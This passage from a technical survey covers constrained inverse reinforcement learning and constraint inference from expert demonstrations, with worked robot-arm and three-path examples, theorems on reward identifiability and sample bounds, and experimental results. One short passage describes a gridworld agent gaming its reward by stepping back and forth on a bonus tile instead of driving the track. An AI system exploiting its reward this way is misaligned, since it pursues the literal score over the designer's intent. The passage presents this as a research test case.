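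The reward and the multipliers $\lambda_i$ are on the same side of the game, opposite the policy. The reward penalises departures from the expert, the multipliers penalise use of the constraint budget, and the policy responds to both at once.

Their algorithm, a form of gradient descent-ascent, adjusts everything in a single loop. It starts with all the weights and multipliers at zero and repeats four steps:

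1. Compute the penalised reward $\sum_j w_j\phi_j - \sum_i\lambda_i c_i$.
2. Improve the policy by one step of natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus. This step multiplies a power of the old action probabilities by an exponential of each action's long-run value. At one particular step size it discards the old probabilities entirely and becomes soft policy iteration.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the expert collects more of than the robot does, lower the weight of each feature that the robot collects more of, and shrink the weights if they have outgrown their bound.
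4. Update each budget's multiplier by the rule in the previous section.

The loop never trains a policy to completion, so it avoids the heavy computation that Ho and Ermon identified. It is less clear whether the loop always converges. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point to existing proofs for two simpler cases, known rewards with constraints and unknown rewards without constraints. In a master's thesis from the same laboratory, *Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning Challenges and Solutions for Real World Implementation*, Chassagne (2023) credits Renard with a proof for the combined algorithm. An alternative is to optimise the occupancy measure $\mu$ directly. The problem is then convex in the Lagrange multipliers and concave in $\mu$, and standard methods come with guarantees, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found the policy version faster and easier to tune.

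### What a binding limit hides

The arm's expert has a reward gap of 2. Without the motor limit it would work 88% of the time, but the limit reduces this to 75%. IRL that ignores the limit infers a gap of 1.10, which is the true gap minus the multiplier of 0.90 calculated in the previous section. With entropy in the objective, any constrained expert behaves like an unconstrained one with reward $r - \sum_i\lambda_i c_i$.

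The folded reward reproduces the expert as long as nothing changes. Three changes to the arm show how it fails when someone reuses it without the constraint:

- A better fan makes the limit unnecessary. An arm with the true reward would now work 88% of the time, but one with the folded reward still works 75%.
- The factory fits a weaker motor that may run only half the time. An arm with the folded reward and no separate constraint works 75% of the time and overheats it.
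- An engineer trains the arm on the same motor without an entropy bonus. Any positive gap then makes constant work the best policy, and the arm exceeds the limit by a third.

The first failure wastes capacity, and the other two are unsafe. Keeping the constraint separate from the reward prevents the unsafe failures, because the planner can then enforce whatever limit applies.

However, knowing the constraint doesn't reveal the true gap. In the arm example, with the policy fully adjusting at each round, the descent-ascent loop starts with the robot working less than the expert. The robot never exceeds the limit on its way to 75%, so the multiplier stays at zero and the gap stops at 1.10 again. If the gap starts at 3 instead, the robot overworks at first. Each update then lowers the gap and raises the multiplier by equal amounts, until the loop stops with a gap of 2.05 and a multiplier of 0.95.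 If the gap starts at 4, it ends at 2.55. All three final gaps reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly while the limit is in force, so the demonstrations provide no basis for choosing between them.

### All the rewards that fit

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour characterise the complete set of rewards that make a given expert optimal. With entropy regularisation of weight $\tau$, and provided Slater's condition holds, a reward fits the expert if and only if it has the form

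$$r(s,a) = \underbrace{\tau \log \pi^E(a|s)}_{\text{behaviour}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\,|\,s,a\big]}_{\text{potential shaping}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{active}} \lambda_i\, c_i(s,a)}_{\text{active constraints}}$$

for some function $\Phi$ of the state and some $\lambda_i \ge 0$. A constraint is active if the expert uses up its whole budget. The formula is the KKT condition for the constrained problem, solved for the reward.

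The first term is the gradient of the regulariser and comes directly from the demonstrations. It gives more frequent actions a higher reward, in units of $\tau$. For the arm, the reward gap is $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$. If the designer assumed an entropy weight of 0.5, the same behaviour would imply a gap of 0.55, so the designer needs to know the expert's entropy weight.

The second term is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. As described in the first section, it cancels along a trajectory and so never changes which policy is best. The arm has only one state, so shaping adds the same constant to the reward for both actions. With entropy regularisation and no constraints, shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward, a result Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute to Cao and colleagues.

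Constraints add the third term. Its possible values form a set of non-negative combinations, called a cone, which extends in one direction only. The arm's reward for working could exceed its reward for resting by 1.10, 2 or 50, because the limit would hold the expert at 75% in each case. The difference can't be lower than 1.10, since the expert would then choose to work less. When a constraint is binding, the expert's behaviour therefore gives only a minimum for how much the expert wanted what the constraint forbids.

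Other regularisers leave a similar ambiguity about the reward even without constraints. Entropy makes an expert give every action some probability, whereas if the regulariser is half the squared length of $\mu$, the arm's unconstrained expert works all the time, and an observer learns only that the reward gap is at least 1. An action that the expert never takes could be slightly worse than the alternative or disastrous. This matters in practice because real demonstrators usually leave out most of the possible actions.

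### When a learned reward transfers

A learned reward may not apply when the robot's surroundings change, because it can include a potential-shaping term whose expectation depends on the transition probabilities of the expert's environment. This undermines the usual argument for learning a reward instead of copying the expert's actions, which is that a reward still applies in new surroundings.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the learned reward contains shaping with $\Phi = 10$ in one state and zero everywhere else, and the robot always leaves that state at the next step. Arriving there brings a spurious bonus of 10. An action that leads there half the time has a penalty of $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 4.5$, which cancels the discounted expected bonus. If the robot moves to a smoother floor, where the same action succeeds 90% of the time, the discounted expected bonus rises to 8.1 but the penalty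 stays at 4.5. The robot then has an incentive of 3.6 that the expert never had.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into a theorem. They say that IRL generalises if every reward that fits the expert leads to the same optimal behaviour in each new situation. Under entropy regularisation, IRL generalises to all transition laws near the original one, and to all budgets, if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. If they do, IRL generalises because adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour. To prove the converse, they first loosen the budgets until no constraint is active, which removes the cone. Any reward that still fits must then differ from the true one by a term that is a valid shaping term for every nearby transition law. They prove that every neighbourhood of the original law, however small, contains two laws whose shaping terms have only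 constants in common, so the two rewards can differ only by a constant.

The theorem implies that if there is more than one state and the designer allows every possible reward, demonstrations from a single setting never determine the reward well enough. This is because, with $n$ states, the shaping terms form an $n$-dimensional space, while the constants form only a one-dimensional one.

A designer can get round this by restricting the reward class. Suppose the reward must be a combination of chosen features. Collect the features as columns of a matrix $F$, and collect the shaping directions and the constraint costs as columns of a matrix $\Xi$. The rank condition is

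$$\operatorname{rank}[F,\ \Xi] = \operatorname{rank} F + \operatorname{rank}\Xi.$$

In words, zero is the only reward the features can express that is also a mixture of shaping and constraint costs. When this condition holds and the features can express the true reward, the demonstrations determine that reward exactly. A designer who knows the transition probabilities and the costs can check the condition before collecting any data. The arm never satisfies it, because every possible reward on two actions is a combination of a constant and the cost of working together. Features that include "being near the hazard" also fail it if nearness to the hazard is the constrained quantity. The features therefore have to describe the task without describing the danger, which is hard to arrange when nobody has a formula for the task.

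### How many demonstrations

Real demonstrations give only an estimate of the expert's occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the consequences for rewards built from $d$ features, none larger than $R$ in size, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. To keep the learned policy's loss within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{32R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta} \right\rceil \ \text{trajectories, each of} \quad T = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\varepsilon/8R)}{\ln\gamma} \right\rceil \ \text{steps}.$$

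With $R = 1$, ten features, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound is 19,173 trajectories. The reward per step lies between $-1$ and 1, so an error of 0.1 is a twentieth of the range. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each trajectory needs 437 steps, and recording the whole set at ten steps a second would take about 230 hours. Using a thousand features would raise the bound to only about 34,000 trajectories, but halving the error would quadruple it.

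The proof uses a worst-case inequality to estimate each feature's average, so the true requirement may be much smaller. It also assumes that an algorithm solves the min-max problem exactly. More importantly, the bound limits the loss only under the expert's true reward, in the environment and under the budgets of the demonstrations. With entropy regularisation, it also keeps the learned policy close to the expert's in the states the expert visits, but it doesn't limit the error in the reward itself. In the arm example, unlimited data would bring the policy to exactly 75% work, but the gap could still be any value from 1.10 upwards.

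### Tests on grids

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory in a simulated grid of 36 cells. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a random neighbouring cell. Two cells carry a reward of 0.5. Two rectangular regions are restricted, and the agent may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each. They compared constrained and unconstrained IRL with two reward classes, one allowing rewards only in the 20 edge cells and the other in all 36. The first class satisfies the rank condition, but the second cannot, because rewards on arbitrary cells can reproduce both costs. All four learners received the expert's exact occupancy measure, so data errors did not affect the results.

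| Learner | Cells that may carry reward | Loss under the original limits | Loss with the limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained IRL | 20 on the edge | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Constrained IRL | all 36 | below 0.000001 | 0.0017 |
| Unconstrained IRL | 20 on the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Unconstrained IRL | all 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The bottom two rows show that allowing rewards everywhere helped unconstrained IRL under the original limits, because it could imitate the effect of those limits by placing low rewards in the right places. The low rewards remained when the limits were removed, and the loss was twice that of the cruder reward class, so a close fit to the expert was a poor predictor of how well the reward would transfer. The rank condition is sufficient for exact recovery, but constrained IRL lost very little even where the condition failed.

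A second experiment used between 10 and 10,000 sampled trajectories. As the data grew, the policy error of constrained IRL fell towards zero, while that of unconstrained IRL remained large, probably because the bounded reward class was too small to include the true reward combined with the penalty. Both methods recovered the reward better when the bound applied to the sum of the weights' absolute values than when it applied to the sum of their squares. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to the fact that the first bound tends to produce few non-zero weights, and the true reward was non-zero in only two cells.

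These tests assume known transition probabilities, which robots seldom have. Chassagne replaced the exact calculations with estimates from the agent's own trajectories and compared the result with a variant of IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns action values directly from demonstrations. On a similar grid with 1,000 expert trajectories, the IQ-Learn variant matched the expert's occupancy measure more closely, with a total difference of 0.06 compared with 0.11 for Chassagne's method, but its reward had a much larger error, 2.69 compared with 0.40. Chassagne then trained new agents on both rewards under new constraints. In three cells, the agent with the IQ-Learn reward kept steering around obstacles that no longer existed, while the other agent headed directly for the exits.

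The comparison is not quite even, because Chassagne fixed the reward at zero in the restricted cells for the descent-ascent method but not for the IQ-Learn variant. Only the IQ-Learn variant could therefore have learned a penalty there. The experiment supports keeping costs out of the reward class more than it supports any ranking of the two algorithms. Chassagne also connected the software to small wheeled robots but made these comparisons only in simulation.

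### Demonstrations from several settings

If no reasonable choice of features satisfies the rank condition, more varied demonstrations can help. Each transition law has its own shaping terms, so a reward that explains the same expert in two environments can differ from the true reward only by shaping terms the environments share. Earlier work showed that two environments are enough if constants are the only shaping terms they share, but it assumed that the expert's policy was fully known in both.

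*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this condition may not be enough when data are finite. In its example, the robot's actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The two environments pass the test, but both experts look nearly optimal under the exact opposite of the true reward. A robot using this reversed reward will pursue the wrong state in an environment where its actions matter. The paper replaces the yes-or-no test with an angle between the two sets of shaping terms. The error bound shrinks as the angle grows, but with entropy regularisation its constant increases exponentially with the planning horizon. A second theorem qualifies the earlier impossibility result by showing that one expert's reward transfers to sufficiently similar environments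 with a small error.

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that requests each demonstration in the environment where it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the reward the most. After a warm-up phase, the worst error over the available environments is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in rotation did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. These are informative because an expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells are equally attractive.

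In the same paper, rewards learned in one fixed environment had a worst-case loss of 0.24 on 1,000 unseen environments when the training set was mixed, compared with 0.20 for copying the expert's actions. The learned reward transferred better than the copied behaviour only after the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

Neither theory includes safety constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggested in their original work that demonstrations under different constraints might also help, and this holds for the arm. An expert with a limit of 95% works 88.1% of the time, so the limit doesn't bind, and the inferred gap is $\ln(0.881/0.119)$, which is the true value of 2.

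## Learning the constraint when the reward is known

When a designer can write down the reward but not the constraint, the rewards that the expert passes up suggest where the constraint lies. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) formalises this idea by choosing the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. Several later ICRL algorithms build on this method.

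The method starts from a nominal model, an MDP with a reward function but without the unknown constraints. The model can be generic, like Scobee and Sastry's example of a car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h, although a particular road may have a limit of 100 km/h. It can also describe the same place at an earlier time, in which case ordinary IRL can supply the reward, and the inferred constraints are whatever has changed since.

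### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model of the expert, but give zero probability to any trajectory that breaks a constraint. Let $C$ be a set of forbidden state-action pairs. If $C$ allows all $N$ demonstrations, their probability is

$$P(\mathcal{D}\,|\,C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{r(\tau_i)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ allowed by } C} e^{r(\tau)}.$$

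If $C$ forbids any demonstration, the probability is zero. The numerators don't depend on $C$, so the most likely constraint is the one that makes $Z(C)$ smallest without ruling out a demonstration. This constraint rules out as much as possible of the behaviour that is likely under the nominal model but absent from the demonstrations.

Suppose three paths lead to a goal, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the expert always takes the middle one. The probability of a single demonstration depends on which paths are forbidden:

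| Forbidden paths | Probability of the middle path |
|---|---|
| none | 0.24 |
| the worst | 0.27 |
| the best | 0.73 |
| the best and the worst | 1 |

Forbidding the best path triples the probability of the demonstration, because the model expected the expert to take that path 67% of the time. Forbidding only the worst path changes the probability little, because the model expected the expert to take it just 9% of the time. The expert avoided both paths, but only avoiding the best one is strong evidence of a constraint. Baert and colleagues draw the same distinction between unvisited states that are forbidden and those that merely offer little reward.

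Yet the probability is highest when both paths are forbidden. In general, forbidding any trajectory that the expert did not use raises the probability, because it removes a positive term from $Z(C)$. If every set of state-action pairs is a candidate, the most likely constraint forbids every pair absent from the demonstrations. Likelihood alone is therefore not enough to decide how much a robot should be forbidden to do.

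### Adding constraints one at a time

Scobee and Sastry limit the damage by considering only small constraints and adding them one by one. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, meaning a property of the situation that the designer has named. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. For each candidate, compute the share of the current model's trajectories that would violate it at some point. A trajectory that enters a forbidden cell five times counts once.
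2. Among the candidates that no demonstration violates, add the one with the largest share to the constraint set.
3. Update the model so that it obeys the new constraint. If a state now has no permitted action, forbid the actions that lead to it as well.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay had earlier looked for constraints where higher-reward trajectories go and the expert does not, but Scobee and Sastry note that this method had no way to rank the possible constraints. The share in the first step ranks them, and it puts states, actions and features on the same scale.

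The greedy algorithm may miss the best combination of constraints, because finding it is computationally hard. After $i$ rounds, it has removed at least a fraction $1-(1-1/i)^i$ of the probability that the best set of $i$ constraints would remove. This fraction is 75% after two rounds and falls towards 63% as $i$ grows. The guarantee covers only how well the constraints explain the demonstrations, so they may still differ from the true ones.

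The algorithm stops adding constraints when the next one would barely improve the match between the model and the demonstrations. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Scobee and Sastry stop when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than 0.1.

In the three-path example, the divergence is 1.41 with nothing forbidden, 0.31 with the best path forbidden and zero with the best and worst paths forbidden. Both reductions exceed 0.1, so the algorithm would wrongly forbid the worst path too. This happens because the expert is more reliable than the model assumes. With $\beta = 3$ instead of 1, the model gives the middle path a probability of 95% once the best path is forbidden. The second reduction is then only 0.05, so the algorithm correctly stops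 after forbidding the best path. The number of constraints it learns therefore depends on how accurately the designer has judged the expert's reliability.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 81 cells with 100 demonstrations. It found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, but an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move. The algorithm inferred fewer false constraints with more demonstrations or a higher stopping threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the data closely but many of its constraints were false.

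They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle and divided the floor into one-foot squares. They used IRL to learn the reward from walks without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but marked only some of its squares, because marking those was enough to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle.

### A classifier in place of a list

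The greedy algorithm needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, and a robot with continuous joint angles has neither. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output lies between 0 and 1. The output is near 1 when the action is allowed in that state and near 0 when it is forbidden. The score for a trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of the outputs at its steps, so one forbidden step rules out the whole trajectory.

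Substituting this product for the yes-or-no test in the likelihood and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{\tau} \big(P_E(\tau) - P_\theta(\tau)\big)\,\frac{\partial \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $P_E(\tau)$ is the share of demonstrations that follow the trajectory $\tau$, and $P_\theta(\tau)$ is its probability under the maximum-entropy policy for the current classifier. The first term raises the permission along the expert's trajectories, and the second, which comes from $Z$, lowers it along the policy's trajectories. Although the second term covers every possible trajectory, it is an average under the policy, so the algorithm can estimate it by running the policy in a simulator, without knowing the transition probabilities.

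The two terms conflict in states that both the expert and the policy visit. Liu and colleagues point out that this can slow training and lead the classifier to forbid safe states. They describe a remedy by Peng and Billard, which first identifies the policy data that is reliably infeasible, then trains the classifier on that data and the expert's.

To discourage needless constraints, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\delta\,|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)|$ for both expert and policy trajectories, with $\delta$ set to 0.5 or 0.6. This penalty may not keep the worst of the three paths open. If the algorithm averages the penalty over the same samples as the likelihood term, the likelihood term pushes the logarithm of that path's permission down with a force equal to the policy's share of trips along it, and the penalty pushes it up with $\delta\zeta$ times that share. Because $\delta\zeta$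 is below one, the permission still falls, only more slowly, and the path stays open only if training ends early enough.

### One round of training

Each round starts by training a policy under the current classifier. Anwar and colleagues do this with the primal-dual method of Tessler and colleagues, giving each trajectory a cost of $1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ and adding an entropy bonus to the reward. Training the policy is the slowest part, so the algorithm updates the classifier several times before training the policy again. Between updates, it reweights the old trajectories with importance weights, which count a sample more if a policy trained under the updated classifier would produce it more often. The weight for each step is the updated classifier's output divided by the old classifier's output.

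The three paths can illustrate one such update. In this example, each path is a single decision with its own permission, which starts at 0.5, and the policy is exactly the one in the likelihood formula. Each permission is the sigmoid of an adjustable parameter, and the step size is 4.

| | Best path | Middle path | Worst path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's share of trips before the update | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
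| Expert's share of trips | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Permission after the update | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Importance weight on old trips | 0.42 | 1.64 | 0.91 |
| Policy's share of trips after the update | 36.6% | 52.7% | 10.8% |

The best path loses permission fastest because the policy uses it most. Multiplying the old shares by the weights gives 0.28, 0.40 and 0.08, which add up to 0.76, so each must be divided by 0.76 to give the new shares. Anwar and colleagues skip this division because they assume that $Z$ barely changes between trainings. In this example, skipping it would understate every share by about a quarter.

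The weights become less reliable as the classifier moves away from the version that produced the samples. The algorithm therefore stops updating the classifier and retrains the policy after ten updates, or sooner if an estimate of the KL divergence between the old and new policies exceeds a limit. It checks the divergence in both directions. In this example, the estimate for the new policy relative to the old one correctly gives an upper bound, 0.40 for a true value of 0.20. The published formula for the opposite direction is twice the logarithm of the average weight, which gives $-0.55$. A KL divergence can't be negative, so that check is unreliable.

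The policy from the inner problem can also differ from the one in the likelihood formula. With an entropy weight of 1, the formula gives a trajectory a probability proportional to $e^{r}\zeta$, while the inner problem with a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ gives $e^{r-\lambda(1-\zeta)}$. The two agree if all permissions are close to 0 or 1 and the multiplier is large, but generally not for permissions in between. To prove that they coincide, Anwar and colleagues choose a separate multiplier for each trajectory, but the algorithm has only one. Liu and colleagues restate the method with a cost of $-\log\zeta$, which removes the discrepancy when the multiplier is 1. Anwar and colleagues also list an entropy weight of zero for all their experiments. The likelihood argument therefore motivates the algorithm but doesn't prove that it finds the most likely constraint.

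### Tests on simulated robots

Anwar and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a reward that an agent could exploit. In a simulated grid, the agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and earned 3 points whenever it moved onto a tile with a dollar sign. Without constraints, it stepped back and forth on one of these tiles and earned more than the expert, who drove around the track. The algorithm learned the intended behaviour from a single demonstration of 200 steps.

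The other two tests used HalfCheetah, a running robot, and Ant, a four-legged robot with 113 numbers in its state. Both robots earned reward for distance in any direction, and moving backwards was easier. The hidden constraint forbade positions below $-3$, which limited how far they could move backwards. The algorithm received 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant.

"Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning" (ICRL) compared its algorithm with two baselines. The first trained a classifier once to separate expert trajectories from those of an unconstrained policy, and it performed much worse than ICRL. The second adapted Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning. It continually trained a classifier to separate expert trajectories from those of the current policy, and added the logarithm of the classifier's output to the known reward. It performed as well as ICRL,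 and both matched the expert.

ICRL and the baselines gave different results when the constraints learned from Ant were applied to two other robots: a simple point robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10, and an Ant with two disabled legs. For the point robot, the researchers retrained the classifiers on position alone, because that is the only part of the state it shares with Ant. Both robots reached expert level with the ICRL constraints. With either baseline's constraints, both robots avoided violations but earned less reward than a robot trained without any constraint, whose episodes ended as soon as it entered the forbidden region.

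Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines learned constraints that forbid too much. Such a constraint does no harm on the original task, where it pushes the robot to imitate the expert, but a robot with a different body or goal needs to go where the expert never went. Good performance on the original task is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned the right constraint.

Baert and colleagues later repeated the transfer tests and also found that the ICRL constraints transferred much better than those of the adversarial baseline. In their runs, however, the baseline led to more violations as well as less reward, so the way it fails seems to depend on details of training. Both studies used the same hidden constraint, a limit on one coordinate that blocked the most rewarding direction. This is about the easiest kind of constraint to infer.

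### Experts who sometimes break the rule

A single violation in the demonstrations prevents Scobee and Sastry's algorithm from learning the constraint. Suppose the expert takes the best of the three paths on one trip in ten and the middle path on the rest. A hard constraint on the best path would rule out those one-in-ten trips, but an expert with no constraint would have taken that path far more often.

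Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, infer soft constraints instead. They fix the budget $b$ and learn only the cost function, since multiplying both by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged. Their theoretical procedure keeps a collection $\Pi$ of all the policies found so far and alternates between two steps:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \ \text{ subject to } \ J_c(\pi)\le b, \quad\text{then add } \pi^* \text{ to } \Pi;$$

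$$c^* = \arg\max_c \min_{\pi\in\Pi} J_c(\pi) \ \text{ subject to } \ J_c(\pi^E)\le b.$$

The second step makes even the cheapest of the past policies as costly as possible while keeping the expert $\pi^E$ within budget.

In the example where the expert takes the best path on one trip in ten, the budget is 0.1 and costs lie between 0 and 1. The first policy always takes the best path. The cost function then gives that path a cost of 1 and the middle path a cost of 0, so the expert's average cost equals the budget. The best policy under this constraint takes the best path on 10% of trips and the middle path on 90%, as the expert does.

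Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the expert's behaviour if no other policy earns the same reward as the expert. This assumption rarely holds for soft constraints. In the example, the expert earns 2.1 per trip on average, but so does a policy that takes the best path 55% of the time and the worst path 45% of the time, so the theorem doesn't cover even this small case. The procedure still succeeds here, which shows that the condition isn't necessary for convergence.

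The practical version does not keep the guarantee. It replaces the minimum over past policies with a weighted average, which is easier to optimise. It also avoids Lagrange multipliers, because they made the constraint step oscillate. Instead, the policy step alternates between bringing the cost within budget and improving the reward, and the constraint step uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expert exceeds the budget. To reduce the conflict where the expert and the policies overlap, the algorithm gives less weight to trajectories that resemble the expert's, which improved results slightly.

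Gaurav and colleagues compared the mean squared error of the learned constraint on two grids and two versions of CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole:

| Task | Adversarial baseline | Anwar and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| CartPole, middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

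The soft-constraint method also matched the expert's behaviour most closely on all four tasks, though its lead was small on Grid B and the first CartPole task. Anwar and colleagues' algorithm did worse than the adversarial baseline on both CartPole tasks. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that the constraints were more complex than those the algorithm was originally tested on, and that it may need careful tuning for each constraint. They ran it mostly with its published settings, so the table may understate how well it can perform.

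Because the method tolerates violations, it treats an expert's careless rule-breaking as permitted and learns a constraint under which that behaviour is optimal. The method also needs many rounds of policy training and in principle takes longer than the baselines.

### Outcomes that depend on chance

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows why the maximum-entropy formula fails when actions have random outcomes. The entropy of a trajectory is the causal entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the environment's responses. An agent that maximises this sum therefore prefers actions with unpredictable results.

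Suppose a robot can carry a plate flat, which has one certain outcome, or tilted, which has two equally likely outcomes, and both options have the same expected reward. Under causal entropy with a weight of 1, the model predicts that an expert will choose each option half the time. Under trajectory entropy with the same weight, the tilted option gets a bonus of $\ln 2$, and the model predicts that the expert will choose it two-thirds of the time. An expert who chose each option half the time would then seem to be avoiding the tilted one, which would be false evidence of a constraint.

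McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, rebuilt the greedy algorithm on causal entropy. When outcomes are random, an expert can't always guarantee that it will stay out of a forbidden state, so they use chance constraints. An action is allowed if its probability of leading to the forbidden state $x$ is at most a tolerance $\psi(x)$. Lower tolerances never reduce the likelihood, so the algorithm normally chooses the lowest one consistent with the demonstrations. If the expert accepted a 5% risk of hitting a shelf but never more, the inferred tolerance is 5%. (The algorithm sets a higher tolerance where a lower one would leave some state without any permitted action.)

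They tested the method on a grid where moves went in a random wrong direction 10% of the time. With 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered the true constraints within five rounds. The sixth constraint it added was false and lay on the edge of the area the expert had visited, so the stopping rule matters here too. The algorithm evaluates all candidates in a single backward pass, but it needs known transition probabilities and a finite set of states. With 1,000 states, one pass takes on the order of a billion operations.

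Baert and colleagues extend causal entropy to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Their policy maximises the known reward plus causal entropy, while its average features must match the expert's. The features $\phi_k(s,a)$ are non-negative, each has a multiplier $\lambda_k$, and the learned cost function is

$$c(s,a) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\phi_k(s,a), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

As in the previous section, a multiplier acts as a reward, but here it can't be negative, whereas there it could have either sign. The algorithm can therefore penalise the policy for collecting more of a feature than the expert, but can't reward it for catching up where it collects less, so all positive incentives have to come from the known reward.

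The features can come from a neural network, which Baert and colleagues train along with the multipliers. Their convergence proof covers only small problems where the features are fixed and the policy learns much faster than the multipliers change.

Causal entropy corrects how the algorithm treats chance, but the algorithm can still forbid too much. If each of the three paths is a feature and the expert never takes the worst one, the policy can match the expert only if that path's cost rises without limit. Allowing a small mismatch would keep the cost finite. Baert and colleagues suggest this for imperfect demonstrations, but all their experiments require an exact match. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses excess caution more directly. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, gives each state-action pair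 a value that combines expected reward with an assessment of safety. It is designed to balance conservative behaviour against trajectories that earn more but may include unsafe steps.

In a simulated grid where random moves sometimes replaced the agent's chosen ones, Baert and colleagues' causal entropy method earned slightly less reward and violated slightly more constraints as the randomness increased. Methods based on trajectory entropy, including that of Anwar and colleagues, worked only when there was little randomness. An older method that samples high-reward trajectories recovered the constraints perfectly when nothing was random, but not reliably otherwise. These results suggest that causal entropy offers little benefit for robots with nearly deterministic dynamics.

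The entropy weight had a large effect even on simulated robots with deterministic dynamics. A swimming robot broke its constraint in 33% of time steps with a weight of 0.00001, 0.2% with 0.0001 and 12% with 0.001. Baert and colleagues attribute failures at low weights to overfitting the demonstrations, and those at high weights to a policy that acts too randomly. They recommend tuning the weight for each environment. Outside a benchmark, for example in a kitchen, the true constraint isn't available, so violations can't be measured directly.

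## Constraint learning as a game, and when it converges

Nobody can count violations of an unknown rule, so confidence that a robot will obey it has to come partly from theory. Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee about both safety and reward by treating ICRL as a game between two algorithms. The policy player trains the policy that earns the most reward within the current constraint. The constraint player then picks the constraint that penalises this policy most relative to the expert.

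### Combining two older games

The game starts from a cautious goal. The designer doesn't know the true cost function but knows a class $\mathcal{C}$ that contains it, and wants the best policy that is at least as safe as the expert under every cost function in the class:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi^E) \ \text{ for every } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

Episodes last $T$ steps, totals are undiscounted, and rewards and costs per step lie between $-1$ and 1. The inequality allows the policy to be safer than the expert, whereas imitation learning would require their costs to be equal.

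A policy that satisfies the tightest of these constraints satisfies them all, so one Lagrange multiplier is enough. Written as a loss for the policy to minimise, the Lagrangian is

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{c\in\mathcal{C},\;\lambda\ge 0} \; J_r(\pi^E) - J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi^E)\big).$$

Collecting the expert's terms and the policy's terms leaves the difference between their scores under the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. If $\mathcal{C}$ is convex, so is the set of all products $\lambda c$, and the difference is linear both in $\lambda c$ and in the policy's occupancy measure. The min-max theorem used for constrained IRL therefore applies, and the order can change:

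$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}} \; \max_{\lambda\ge 0} \; \min_\pi \; J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi^E) - J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi).$$

When $c$ is fixed, the formula is the constrained reinforcement learning game between the multiplier and the policy, with the expert's own cost as the budget. Treating $\lambda c$ as a single unknown turns it into the IRL game, where the goal is to find the reward that gives the expert the least regret. Here, though, the reward is already known, and the learner may only add a penalty from the class.

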